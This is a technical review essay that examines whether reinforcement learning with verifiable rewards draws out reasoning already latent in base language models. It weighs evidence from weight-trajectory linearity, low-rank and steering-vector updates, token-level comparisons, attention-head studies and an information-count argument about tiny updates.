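(W + tΔW)(x + tΔx) = Wx + t(ΔWx + WΔx) + t²ΔWΔx

In the layer that Wang and colleagues examined, the t² term was negligible, and most of the change came from WΔx, the original weights acting on a slightly changed input. They say the same derivation applies to attention, but the derivation covers multiplication by a single matrix, and attention also includes a softmax, so it needs separate evidence. Their evidence is that activations throughout the model, except in the first layer, followed nearly straight lines.

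If training follows a straight line, early changes in the weights should predict later ones. Wang and colleagues took the change in weights over the first 300 steps and extrapolated it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved up to a predicted step of about 900, then fell. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated slopes, which grow with distance, although curvature in the network itself would produce the same pattern. Extrapolation worked better when they alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated ones. The model then exceeded 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100.

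### Why might the path be straight?

Wang and colleagues reject the obvious explanation for the linearity, that RLVR changes the weights too little for any curve to show. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, and raising the learning rate tenfold left the median R² at 0.84, even though it made the model worse. The linearity also remained when they replaced Adam, which smooths out successive updates, and when they trained a Qwen3-8B base model without any SFT beforehand.

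They attribute the straight path to noisy rewards. An attempt that halves 48 correctly but then adds wrongly gets no reward, so the update discourages the halving too. Over many attempts, these accidental effects tend to cancel out, as do those of differences in wording, and what remains would keep pushing the weights in roughly the same direction. Noise would also explain why raising the learning rate can't replace extrapolation. Individual gradients had a correlation of less than 0.03 with the main direction of training, so larger steps mostly amplify noise.

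To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT by reversing the sign of the loss for randomly chosen tokens, so that training made the correct token less probable. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell as they added more noise. Noise can therefore make a training path straighter, but the median R² stayed well below the values for RLVR, so noise may be only part of the explanation.

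They also give a mathematical argument, which draws on the theory of lazy training. Near the starting weights θ₀, a network's output f is approximately

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(θ₀) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the change in the output per small change in that weight. Training is lazy if these slopes stay almost constant throughout. The network is then nearly linear in its weights, though it remains a nonlinear function of its input. The neural tangent kernel, a central tool of this theory, measures how similar the slopes are for two inputs, and therefore how much training on one affects the output for the other.

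Wang and colleagues apply this to GRPO. If the slopes barely change, the average update keeps roughly the same direction, which they call v_R. This is the direction that, on average, most increases the log-probability of the correct answers the starting model already writes. The strength of the update is √(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's current success rate. It stays between 0.5 and 2 while p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the weights move at a moderately steady pace in that range.

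Wang and colleagues cite some independent support for the assumption, a finding by Malladi and colleagues that language model fine-tuning is often lazy. But the proof fits poorly with the rest of their explanation. It covers only the average update, which contains no noise. It also limits the error only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and Wang and colleagues had just rejected small changes as the explanation. The proof therefore shows that lazy training would produce a nearly straight path, but not that noisy rewards make the path straight.

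### One dominant direction

Two other studies found that RLVR updates are simpler than their billions of changed weights suggest. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted each matrix's starting weights from its final ones and used the singular value decomposition to split the difference into rank-1 terms. They kept only the strongest term, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the starting model. On average, this rank-1 version had 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy. Models trained by SFT, or by imitating a stronger model's answers, needed many more terms.

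Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering 99% of the gain, but their measure is a ratio of total accuracies, so a model can score well before it has gained much. In one of their runs, the model reached 76% of its final accuracy after a tenth of its training. The rank-1 version still seems to have kept nearly all of the gain, though perhaps slightly less than 99%.

They also added the rank-1 update at different strengths. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off and peaked at about 70% of full strength. So even along this one direction, benchmark accuracy is not proportional to the size of the update.

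Their acceleration method, AlphaRL, fits a linear relationship between the direction of each matrix's rank-1 update and the model's accuracy at successive checkpoints, then uses the fit to predict the final update. Using the first 40% of a training run on Qwen3-8B-Base, it predicted a model that averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% after full training. Using only the first 10%, the predicted model averaged 46.5%. The linear relationship was weaker in the attention matrices, which produce the keys and values on which the commenter's argument depends, than in the gate, up and down matrices. However, Wang and colleagues, who measured weights against training steps, found high linearity in both groups.

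*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "rank-1" in a different sense. Its method, RELEX, treats a matrix's change at each checkpoint as one long list of numbers. It then finds the single pattern of change that best reproduces all the lists when multiplied by a different number at each checkpoint. That pattern can have any rank as a matrix. For most matrices, the multiplier rose almost linearly with the training step, with an R² above 0.98.

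That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight line would also fit a random walk well. If the weights took independent random steps, the multiplier for the main pattern would follow a quarter of a sine wave, rising almost straight and then flattening. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of about 0.96. The main pattern's dominance is not much stronger evidence. In the matrix for which Wei and colleagues give a breakdown, it accounted for 81% of the variation captured by the top five patterns, and a long random walk would give about 84%. Whether the pattern predicts useful models is a better test of whether the trend is real.

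The effect is often close to linear. RELEX used the first 75 steps of a 500-step run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to predict weights that scored 71.6% on MATH, compared with 71.5% from real training and 48.2% before training. Results for Qwen3-4B-Base were equally close. These runs started from models without instruction tuning, so they are more relevant to base models than most of Wang and colleagues' runs.

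Extrapolating too far, however, could make the model worse than it was before training. Predictions from the first 50 steps on Qwen3-8B-Base scored 84.7% at step 500, but 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, compared with 73.9% for the untrained model. Using the first 125 steps instead kept accuracy at 85.6% at step 1,000, but on the 4-billion-parameter model, a longer observation period made distant predictions worse. The early direction evidently predicts later training well for a while, and how long depends on the model. Chen and colleagues argue that the dominant part of the update need not evolve linearly, and train a separate model to predict its path.

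### Full training avoids the directions that TinyLoRA uses

These results would be stronger evidence about TinyLoRA if its updates resembled those of full training, but there are reasons to think they do not. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models whose rank the paper reports, the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' single dominant term, because rank counts every independent direction, however weak, so an update of nearly full rank can have one strong term and thousands of faint ones.

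When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. One such run scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for training all the weights. Training those weights was evidently enough, but this does not show that the other weights had received no gradient in the original run.

Many of the "unchanged" weights had probably received updates too small to record. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart, so a much smaller change is lost in rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. Using a test designed for bfloat16, the paper found that RLVR left between 36% and 92% of weights unchanged. In DeepScaleR,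 the source of Wang and colleagues' main checkpoints, it left 54% unchanged. Since Wang and colleagues excluded constant weights, their R² values for that run may describe only about half of the model.

Zhu and colleagues also studied where the recorded changes occur. A matrix's principal directions are the input–output pairings with the largest singular values. RLVR hardly altered these directions or their singular values, while SFT altered both considerably. The weights that contribute most to the principal directions also changed less often under RLVR than chance would predict. They then trained only selected groups of weights. Training the half that contributes most to the principal directions gave the worst results. Training the other half plus the smallest weights nearly matched full training while updating about 70% of the parameters.

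They say this happens because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Each step tends to keep the output probabilities close to what they were, and a change along a principal direction would disturb them too much, so the update goes elsewhere. To support this, they rearranged the weights inside some layers without changing the model's outputs, and the updates in those layers no longer landed in their usual places. The structure left by pretraining therefore seems to influence where reinforcement learning changes the model. This doesn't show that pretraining supplied the ability, since a new skill might also be easiest to store in particular places.

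TinyLoRA can adjust only the two strongest terms of each matrix, which are the directions that full RLVR avoids. Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the principal directions. PiSSA did not clearly improve on ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. On this evidence, TinyLoRA should learn poorly from reinforcement learning.

The results don't strictly contradict each other. Full training avoids the strong directions when others are available, but that doesn't mean training along them can't work, and TinyLoRA's coefficients may move too little to cause the instability seen with PiSSA. Strong directions might even suit a simple, widespread adjustment, such as making token choices less random. But TinyLoRA probably doesn't learn a smaller version of the update that full training makes, and the straight paths that Wang, Cai and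 Wei and their colleagues found are only indirect evidence about it.

### What near-linearity supports

If TinyLoRA's effect is nevertheless nearly linear in the size of its update δ, the change in any output f is approximately ∇f(θ₀)·δ, where the gradient is taken at the frozen model's weights θ₀. Comparing two quantities, or applying a rule only when a condition holds, requires nonlinear computation. In that case the update adds none, so the frozen model must supply it, and this part of the commenter's argument is sound.

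In Natalia's problem, a small, nearly linear change in one probability could correct the answer. Suppose a model has correctly written 48 / 2 = 24. It stops there with probability 0.55 and goes on to the addition with probability 0.45, so under greedy decoding it always stops and answers 24. If an update adds 0.5 to the score for going on, the probability of going on rises to 0.57, almost exactly the linear estimate, and greedy decoding reaches the second step. The model can already compute 48 + 24 = 72 with its original weights, so the update doesn't have to supply any arithmetic.

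But the frozen model would not have used that ability on its own. With greedy decoding, it would have answered 24 every time. The change needed also depends on how likely the model already was to go on to the addition. If it had done so only once in 1,000 attempts, the score would have had to rise by about 7 before going on became the more likely choice, which is far beyond the range where the linear estimate works.

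Wang and colleagues go further than the commenter, arguing that linearity gives mathematical support to the view that RLVR elicits existing abilities, because training mainly amplifies reasoning patterns established early on. Their direction v_R does come from correct answers that the starting model can already write. But that describes the average update, assuming lazy training, and does not show what the model can do after thousands of steps.

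Lazy training shows that a network can learn something new even when the effect of the update is nearly linear. In theory, a sufficiently wide network with random starting weights can learn a task while its weights barely move and its output stays nearly linear in them. The random starting weights determine all the slopes, yet nobody would say that the ability was already latent in them. Such a network learns by adjusting an enormous number of weights, while TinyLoRA adjusts 13 numbers. Any case for latent reasoning therefore has to rest on how little information the update contains rather than on near-linearity alone.

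## What changes inside a model when it learns to reason?

TinyLoRA trains very few parameters, but their effect still varies from token to token. A steering vector is more restricted, because the model adds the same vector to its activations for every input and its weights don't change. If such a vector makes a model much better at mathematics, the original weights must still compute everything in its answers that depends on the particular problem.

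### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer of four models. The model adds each vector to its layer's output, for every token of the problem and of its own answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and represents each token with 1,536 numbers, so its vectors contain 43,008 trained numbers in total. They used RLVR and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and inside a box (a LaTeX command that marks the final result). For comparison, they trained a rank-4 LoRA and, separately, all the weights in the same way.

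The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per problem, for models trained and tested on the same problem set.

| Model | Problems | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
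| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

Sinii and colleagues also tested each model on the problem set it had not trained on, for 16 comparisons in all. Steering vectors beat full training in five, tied in one and lost in ten. Their scores ranged from 7.9 points above full training to 6.9 below, and averaged 1.5 below. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters guards against overfitting, but they also say that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full training might have won some of the five with other settings.

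The gains over the untrained models are less reliable. A score of 0.6% on GSM8K is implausibly low for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 22.6% in Kulkarni and colleagues' tests. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 51.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 45.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, using greedy decoding and a language model as the grader. The untrained models in the table probably solved many problems without putting the answer in a box. Against the higher baselines, steering vectors gained about 20 to 25 points on GSM8K rather than 70, which is still a large gain for a method that only adds a constant vector.

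Sinii and colleagues compared each vector with the directions that the model's last step uses to score tokens, and listed the 50 closest tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 2 pointed towards programming terms and the names of people and places, the vector at layer 17 towards words such as "correctness" and "precision", and the vector at layer 30 towards "because", "therefore" and "however". The late vectors may well make connecting words more likely. The early ones are harder to interpret this way, because dozens of layers process the activations before the model scores any token.

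Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the base model already has. They acknowledge that this assumes a steering vector can strengthen features already in the network but can't create new ones. The assumption is plausible but not obviously true, because adding the same vector can have different effects on different inputs. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its input is −2 for one problem and −0.5 for another, so it outputs zero for both. If a steering vector adds 1 to each input, the unit still outputs zero for the first problem but 0.5 for the second. The vector therefore lets the rest of the network respond to a difference between the problems that was already there.

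### The part of an update that every input shares

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning, which could treat every input differently, ends up doing much the same as applying a constant shift to every input. They used 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, of which fourteen were instruction-tuned, three were base models and one had received only SFT. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 26 benchmarks: 17 tasks with labelled answers and nine "behaviours", such as answering in French or copying the input.

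For each input, Gröger and colleagues subtracted the activation before adaptation from the activation after it. They then split the difference into the average over all inputs and a remainder specific to that input. Suppose training changes an activation by (3, 1) for one problem and by (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), and the input-specific parts are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared part has a squared length of 9 and each remainder has a squared length of 1, so the shared part accounts for 90% of what they call the energy of the change.

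On the 17 tasks, the shared part held 83% of the energy. Much of this would have happened without any learning. The cosine between a single input's change and the shared part, which is 1 when the two point the same way, averaged 0.91 for the trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. The random LoRAs probably scored this high because activations at the end of similar prompts are similar, so any fixed matrix produces similar changes from them.

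Better evidence comes from taking the trained LoRAs apart. At each matrix, Gröger and colleagues replaced what the LoRA adds with its average, so that the model received the same vector whatever the input. This shared part alone kept 85% of the LoRA's gain on the tasks in each of the three base models. Subtracting it instead still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. Since the shared part and the rest can each produce most of the gain without the other, they must largely duplicate each other.

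They then trained the constant push directly, as a "shift adapter" with one vector per layer. It has the same form as Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors, but it learns from example answers instead of rewards. The adapter averaged 0.746 accuracy on the 17 tasks, compared with 0.745 for the rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the untrained models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has 43,008 trainable parameters, while the LoRA has 9.2 million. The two methods also tended to fix the same mistakes. When one method corrected an untrained model's mistake, the other also corrected it 82% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, but it was limited to 500 steps and used bfloat16 weights, which may have rounded away small changes.

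Few of these tasks involve a long chain of thought. They include classifying news articles, judging a sentence's sentiment, and answering multiple-choice questions on science, law and medicine. The closest to school mathematics is AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The shift adapter raised accuracy on it from 0.297 to 0.392. Always choosing the most common answer would score 0.248, so even the adapted models solved few of these problems. GSM8K appears only in side experiments.

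In one of those side experiments, on six benchmarks including GSM8K, Gröger and colleagues found that the LoRA kept 83% of its gain when switched on only while the model read the question, but 12% when switched on only while it wrote the answer. This makes sense if adaptation mostly determines what kind of answer the model gives. A chain of thought contains many later decisions, such as whether to check a step, and a constant vector may work less well for those. LoRA beat steering vectors in most comparisons in Sinii and colleagues' experiments, where models did write out solutions, but the two tied in Gröger and colleagues' experiments.

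### Can a constant vector teach something new?

Two of the nine behaviours test this, because their rules are arbitrary and pretraining cannot have supplied them. In the cipher, the model must replace the first letter of the input according to a fixed substitution. In the lookup, it must answer with the word that a table of 26 entries assigns to that letter. With only its shared part, the LoRA kept 84% of its gain on the cipher and 64% on the lookup. The average of 74% is lower than the 92% it kept for copying and similar rules that the models could already follow. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the shared part contributes less when the base model has not already learned the rule.

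The contrast is less sharp when the ordinary tasks are included. The shared part kept 69% of the gain on two sets of expert questions and 66% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, compared with 84% on the cipher. If a lower percentage means that the model had to learn more that was new, it had to learn more for HellaSwag than for an arbitrary cipher.

A shift adapter trained directly on these rules also learned them, scoring 0.83 on the cipher and the lookup in one comparison. A constant vector can therefore carry information that the base model never had, which contradicts Sinii and colleagues' assumption if "features" includes facts. Gröger and colleagues argue that the vector supplies only the table, while the frozen model supplies the ability to find the first letter and use the matching entry. In mathematics, then, a successful steering vector might supply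 some missing knowledge, but the procedure for applying it to a new problem still has to come from the base model's weights.

If shift adapters depend on abilities formed in pretraining, they should fail when a model hasn't yet formed those abilities. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on 15 checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. After nine billion tokens of pretraining, a shift raised accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 0.57 to 0.86. On the harder tasks, which included science questions and sentence completion, adapted models did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until 105 billion tokens, about 3% of the way through the main stage of pretraining. LoRA did no better at those checkpoints, even though it could treat each input differently.

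After nine billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 scripts, such as Thai, while a shift adapter could do so in at most eight. At 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41. So LoRA taught the early checkpoint something that the shift adapter's constant push could not bring out, but later the push was enough. This is good evidence that the success of a constant push depends on what the model has already learned. The same test with chains of thought would be better evidence about reasoning.

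### A direction for backtracking

If reinforcement learning or SFT reuses parts of the base model, it should be possible to find some of them. In a LessWrong post, Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for one behind backtracking, which is when a model stops to reconsider, often starting with "Wait". They collected chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o mark the sentences where the model backtracked. They then fed this text to the base model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its layer 10 activations over the five tokens starting 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence. They compared the average of these activations with an average from elsewhere to get a steering vector.

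Adding the vector to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, made it write "Wait" and "But" much more often. The vector came from the base model, but adding it to that model never caused backtracking. A vector computed from the fine-tuned model's activations was very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and it also caused backtracking only in the fine-tuned model.

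A comparison with output tokens, like the one Sinii and colleagues used, suggests that the vector does not simply raise the score of the word "Wait". Random noise and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step had much weaker effects. Ward, Lin and colleagues therefore think that the base model represents something that comes before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to act on it. They tested whether this might be uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. They measured how often the model wrote certain words, which it can do without finding or correcting a mistake.

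A better vector might have made the base model backtrack. Ward, Lin and colleagues extracted theirs from activations. When Gröger and colleagues compared trained and extracted vectors on nine behaviours, the trained ones scored 0.68 on average and the best extracted ones 0.17. However, Venhoff and colleagues trained vectors for this same pair of models, and those failed too.

### Steering the base model at chosen tokens

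Venhoff and colleagues divide reasoning into two skills, carrying out a type of step and knowing when to take it. To find the types, they averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains of thought and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages. The autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each average from a few directions in a short list, so each direction comes to represent a common type of sentence. They chose a list of 5 to 15 types for each reasoning model. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.

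The two models then solve problems together, each predicting every next token. If their predictions match, that token goes into the solution. If they differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activation to pick a type of step. The base model then adds the vector for that type, at a strength set by a small extra network, and writes the token itself.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of base and reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH500 and another sample from MATH. Four of the reasoning models came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. For these, the steered base model closed 76% of the gap to the reasoning model on average, with steering at about 5% to 12% of tokens. Another four were distilled by SFT on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. For those, they report an average of 11%, though the 12 results they list average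 8.5%. The two smallest pairs, one of which was Ward, Lin and colleagues' Llama pair, gained almost nothing.

The fairest comparison uses three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, the base model scored about 61% and the reasoning models between 96% and 98%. Steering raised the base model's score to 81.8% with vectors for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but only to 66.4% with vectors for the distilled model and 66.3% with vectors for QwQ-32B, which had received SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning also changes the abilities themselves. They acknowledge that their method might just be worse at finding vectors for the distilled models.

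Several checks suggest that the choice of vector matters. For two of the pairs, replacing the chosen type of step with a random one reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions removed the gain for the smaller model and left 28% for the larger.

The steered model is not reasoning independently, though, because the reasoning model still monitors every token. By a rough count, the interventions could carry enough information to reveal the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that there are too few of them. Choosing among 15 types conveys up to 3.9 bits, so 18 interventions in a 300-token solution could convey about 70 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only about 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors encode answers this way, and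 their meanings would make them awkward to use as a code, but the small number of interventions does not rule out that they help with the content of the solution.

Of the three senses of "latent", these results mostly support the one about parts. The base model can often carry out a reasoning step with outside guidance on what to do next, but reinforcement learning has to provide that guidance. On the harder problems, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. This is probably because training also improved something besides the timing of steps, or because the vectors captured the steps imperfectly.

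### How many tokens does reinforcement learning change?

Another way to compare two models is to give them the same text and see where they would continue differently. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, did this with four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. They had the base model solve MATH500 problems with greedy decoding and checked which token the trained model would have preferred at each position.

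The models disagreed at between 1% and 4% of positions. The trained model's choice there was on average about the base model's second most likely token, and it fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions. The base model was also more uncertain where the two disagreed. Its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens, was about 8 to 13 times higher at these positions than elsewhere. Akgül and colleagues call this "sparse policy selection", meaning that at a few branching points, reinforcement learning makes the model commit to one of the tokens it already rated as likely.

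One causal test let the base model write but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. The result matched the trained model's accuracy exactly in all four pairs. With greedy decoding, however, this match is almost guaranteed. The base model's token stays only where it is the same as the trained model's, so the finished text is what the trained model would have written alone.

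A second, more informative version of the experiment inserted the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, whether or not the models disagreed there. Replacing between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens matched the trained model's accuracy for one 7-billion-parameter pair, came close for another, and gave a substantial part of the gain for the other two. So the base model's uncertainty largely shows where tokens need replacing, but not which tokens to choose.

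Changing a small share of tokens can still make a large difference. At 2%, a 1,000-token solution contains 20 changed tokens. If the base model gave each one a probability of 0.3 and the solution needed all of them, it would produce that solution about once in 29 billion attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many changes affect only the wording and a problem usually has several correct solutions. But even if each token is among the base model's top five, the model may never produce the whole solution, and only repeated sampling can test whether it does.

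Akgül and colleagues' training method, ReasonMaxxer, supports their view more directly. It collects a few hundred solutions from the base model and keeps only problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Like GRPO, it then favours tokens from correct attempts over tokens from wrong ones, but it does so only where entropy is high and keeps the model's other predictions unchanged. They report that on six mathematics benchmarks, with models from three families, it matched or beat full reinforcement learning while using only tens of problems and minutes on one GPU. Because the method learns only from problems the base model sometimes solves, the gains on these benchmarks apparently did not require discovering solutions to problems the base model could not solve.

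### Are there new attention heads?

The findings so far suggest that training mostly redirects what is already in the model. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report what sounds like quite a different result, that post-training produces specialised attention heads for reasoning that were not active before. An attention head is one of several attention operations that a transformer layer runs in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices.

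Their method estimates how much each connection between parts of the model contributes to its output and keeps the strongest connections as a "circuit" for the task. An attention head counts as emergent if it is in the circuit after training but wasn't before. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by SFT on long worked solutions, many heads emerged, about half of them in the first 100 steps, and most stayed to the end. Under GRPO, fewer heads emerged, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

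They then switched off between five and ten emergent heads in each of two distilled models to test whether the heads mattered. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AIME 2025 score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%, and the AMC score fell from 66.2% to 59.0%. But switching off heads from the base model's circuit lowered the AMC score more, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, or four more problems out of 30. Results were more consistent for the model they had trained themselves with SFT, where switching off about ten emergent heads brought most scores close to zero.

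Training doesn't add heads to a model, so an "emergent" head may be one that was slightly too weak to enter the circuit before training. Park and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of these heads already affected the model's answers. They took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and halved their output in the model from before training. Its score fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of only three problems, and rose from 56% to 63% on MATH. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways.

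*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) describes heads that take on a new role although none of their weights change. Jin and colleagues gave models short programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, and asked for the value of D without a chain of thought. Thirteen base models could reliably follow chains of only about one to four lines. Jin and colleagues then added a rank-8 LoRA at the input of one layer of Qwen3-8B and trained only its 65,537 parameters. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%.

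The LoRA works on each token separately, so the frozen heads in later layers have to move information between lines. Without the LoRA, heads usefully attend only from a line to the one it refers to directly. With it, heads in successive layers read two, three, four, six and then seven lines up the chain, passing along which chain each line belongs to. When Jin and colleagues switched off eight of these long-reading heads, accuracy on 16-line chains fell to 65%, compared with 90% when they switched off eight random heads from the same layers. Such heads could well show up as new in a before-and-after comparison like Park and colleagues', because they do a job they didn't do before, even though pretraining set all their weights.

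So new heads and reused parts can both be real, because a head can do something new on a given task with weights it already had. Pretraining must first supply suitable weights, as in Gröger and colleagues' tests. When Jin and colleagues repeated the training on OLMo checkpoints, the LoRA extended the model's reach to about 10 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and to 24 after 336 billion, while the untrained model stayed below two.

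This doesn't settle what happened in Park and colleagues' models, whose training could change the heads' own weights. One could test this by restoring the original weights of the emergent heads, leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged, and checking whether it still solves the problems. That seems more likely for heads that emerge under GRPO than for those that emerge under SFT on long solutions. Such SFT activated more heads in Park and colleagues' experiments, and models trained this way were also the ones Venhoff and colleagues could hardly imitate by steering. Gröger and colleagues also used supervised training, and a constant vector was enough, but their examples contained short answers instead of another model's reasoning. The content of the training examples may therefore matter more than whether the training is supervised.

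## Does a small update prove that the ability was already there?

The most rigorous argument for latent reasoning is that the 13 numbers Morris and colleagues trained hold too little information to teach a model to reason, though they might help it use an ability it already has. The numbers take up 26 bytes, which is enough to store the instruction "Find each step, then do it". That instruction might help a pupil who reads English and knows some arithmetic, but nobody could learn arithmetic from it.

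### Counting the bits

The update consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, or 208 bits in total, so it has at most 2²⁰⁸ possible values, about 4 × 10⁶². The frozen weights, the fixed random matrices and the rule for sharing coefficients determine in advance which model each value produces. Training can only select one of these models.

On GSM8K, the reported rise from 76% to 91% is about 200 extra correct answers on the 1,319 test problems. The real gain was probably smaller, because the starting score seems too low. A list of 200 answers would take about 2,000 bits if every answer were a whole number below 1,000. Training did not include the test problems, but even if it had, the update is too small to store that list. The update must therefore change something general about how the model works, while the frozen weights supply the calculations for each problem.

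The amount of training doesn't affect this argument, because the update could store at most 208 of the 90,000 bits that the rewards might have carried.

Still, a 26-byte (208-bit) update can hold something new. In the cipher task of Gröger and colleagues, the model had to learn an arbitrary substitution of letters. Specifying one of the 26! possible substitutions takes about 88 bits, so 208 bits are enough for two ciphers that the model has never seen. The bit count shows that most of a method for solving word problems must come from the frozen model, but the update could still supply part of it.

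### Selecting a solution the model would never have written

Suppose a solution takes 40 steps, and after each one the model continues with probability 0.2 and otherwise stops. It finishes about once in 10²⁸ attempts, so nobody would ever see a complete solution by sampling. Now suppose that training a single 16-bit number raises the probability of continuing to 0.95. The model then finishes 13% of the time. That number makes the solution about 2⁹⁰ times as probable because the model applies it after every step.

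The ability in this example counts as latent if the test is whether a small update can bring it out, but not if the test is whether it appears when the original model is sampled. A short update can produce a model that solves the problem even if the original would never have solved it unaided.

Calling an ability "selectable" can be a weak claim, as ordinary software shows. The 15 characters `print(48+48//2)` make the programming language Python output 72, the answer to Natalia's problem. Python supplies the addition and division, and the program combines them. Few people would say that Python could already solve the problem, although it had all the parts. The comparison is limited, because this program solves only one problem, and no 26-character program could make Python read and solve the rest of GSM8K.

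The length of an update is also weak evidence of how hard it was to find. A 26-byte update has 2²⁰⁸ possible values. If one in 100 of them worked, a few hundred random guesses would almost certainly include one that did. If only one worked, guessing would be hopeless, and training would need rewards that led to it step by step.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives an example of how much the search matters. It compares TinyLoRA updates trained with rewards alone to updates trained with a teacher, a copy of the model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning with a much larger LoRA. In the second method, the model being trained wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. On mathematics problems, this method reached training rewards about 10%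 higher after the same number of steps. Both methods chose from the same kind of list, but the teacher's feedback helped the second find a better update.

### Small updates to random networks

If a small update could only bring out an existing ability, it should not help a network with random weights. Whether it does help depends on what counts as "small". In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze almost all the weights of image classifiers at random values. They trained only two numbers for each feature the network computes, a multiplier and an added constant.

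The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing scores 10%. A 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with only 8,300 trained parameters, less than 0.5% of its total. Training all 1.7 million gave 93.3%. An 866-layer network reached 82% with about 65,000 trained parameters, but only 56% when the same number of randomly chosen weights were trained instead. The multipliers worked partly by switching off about a third of the random features.

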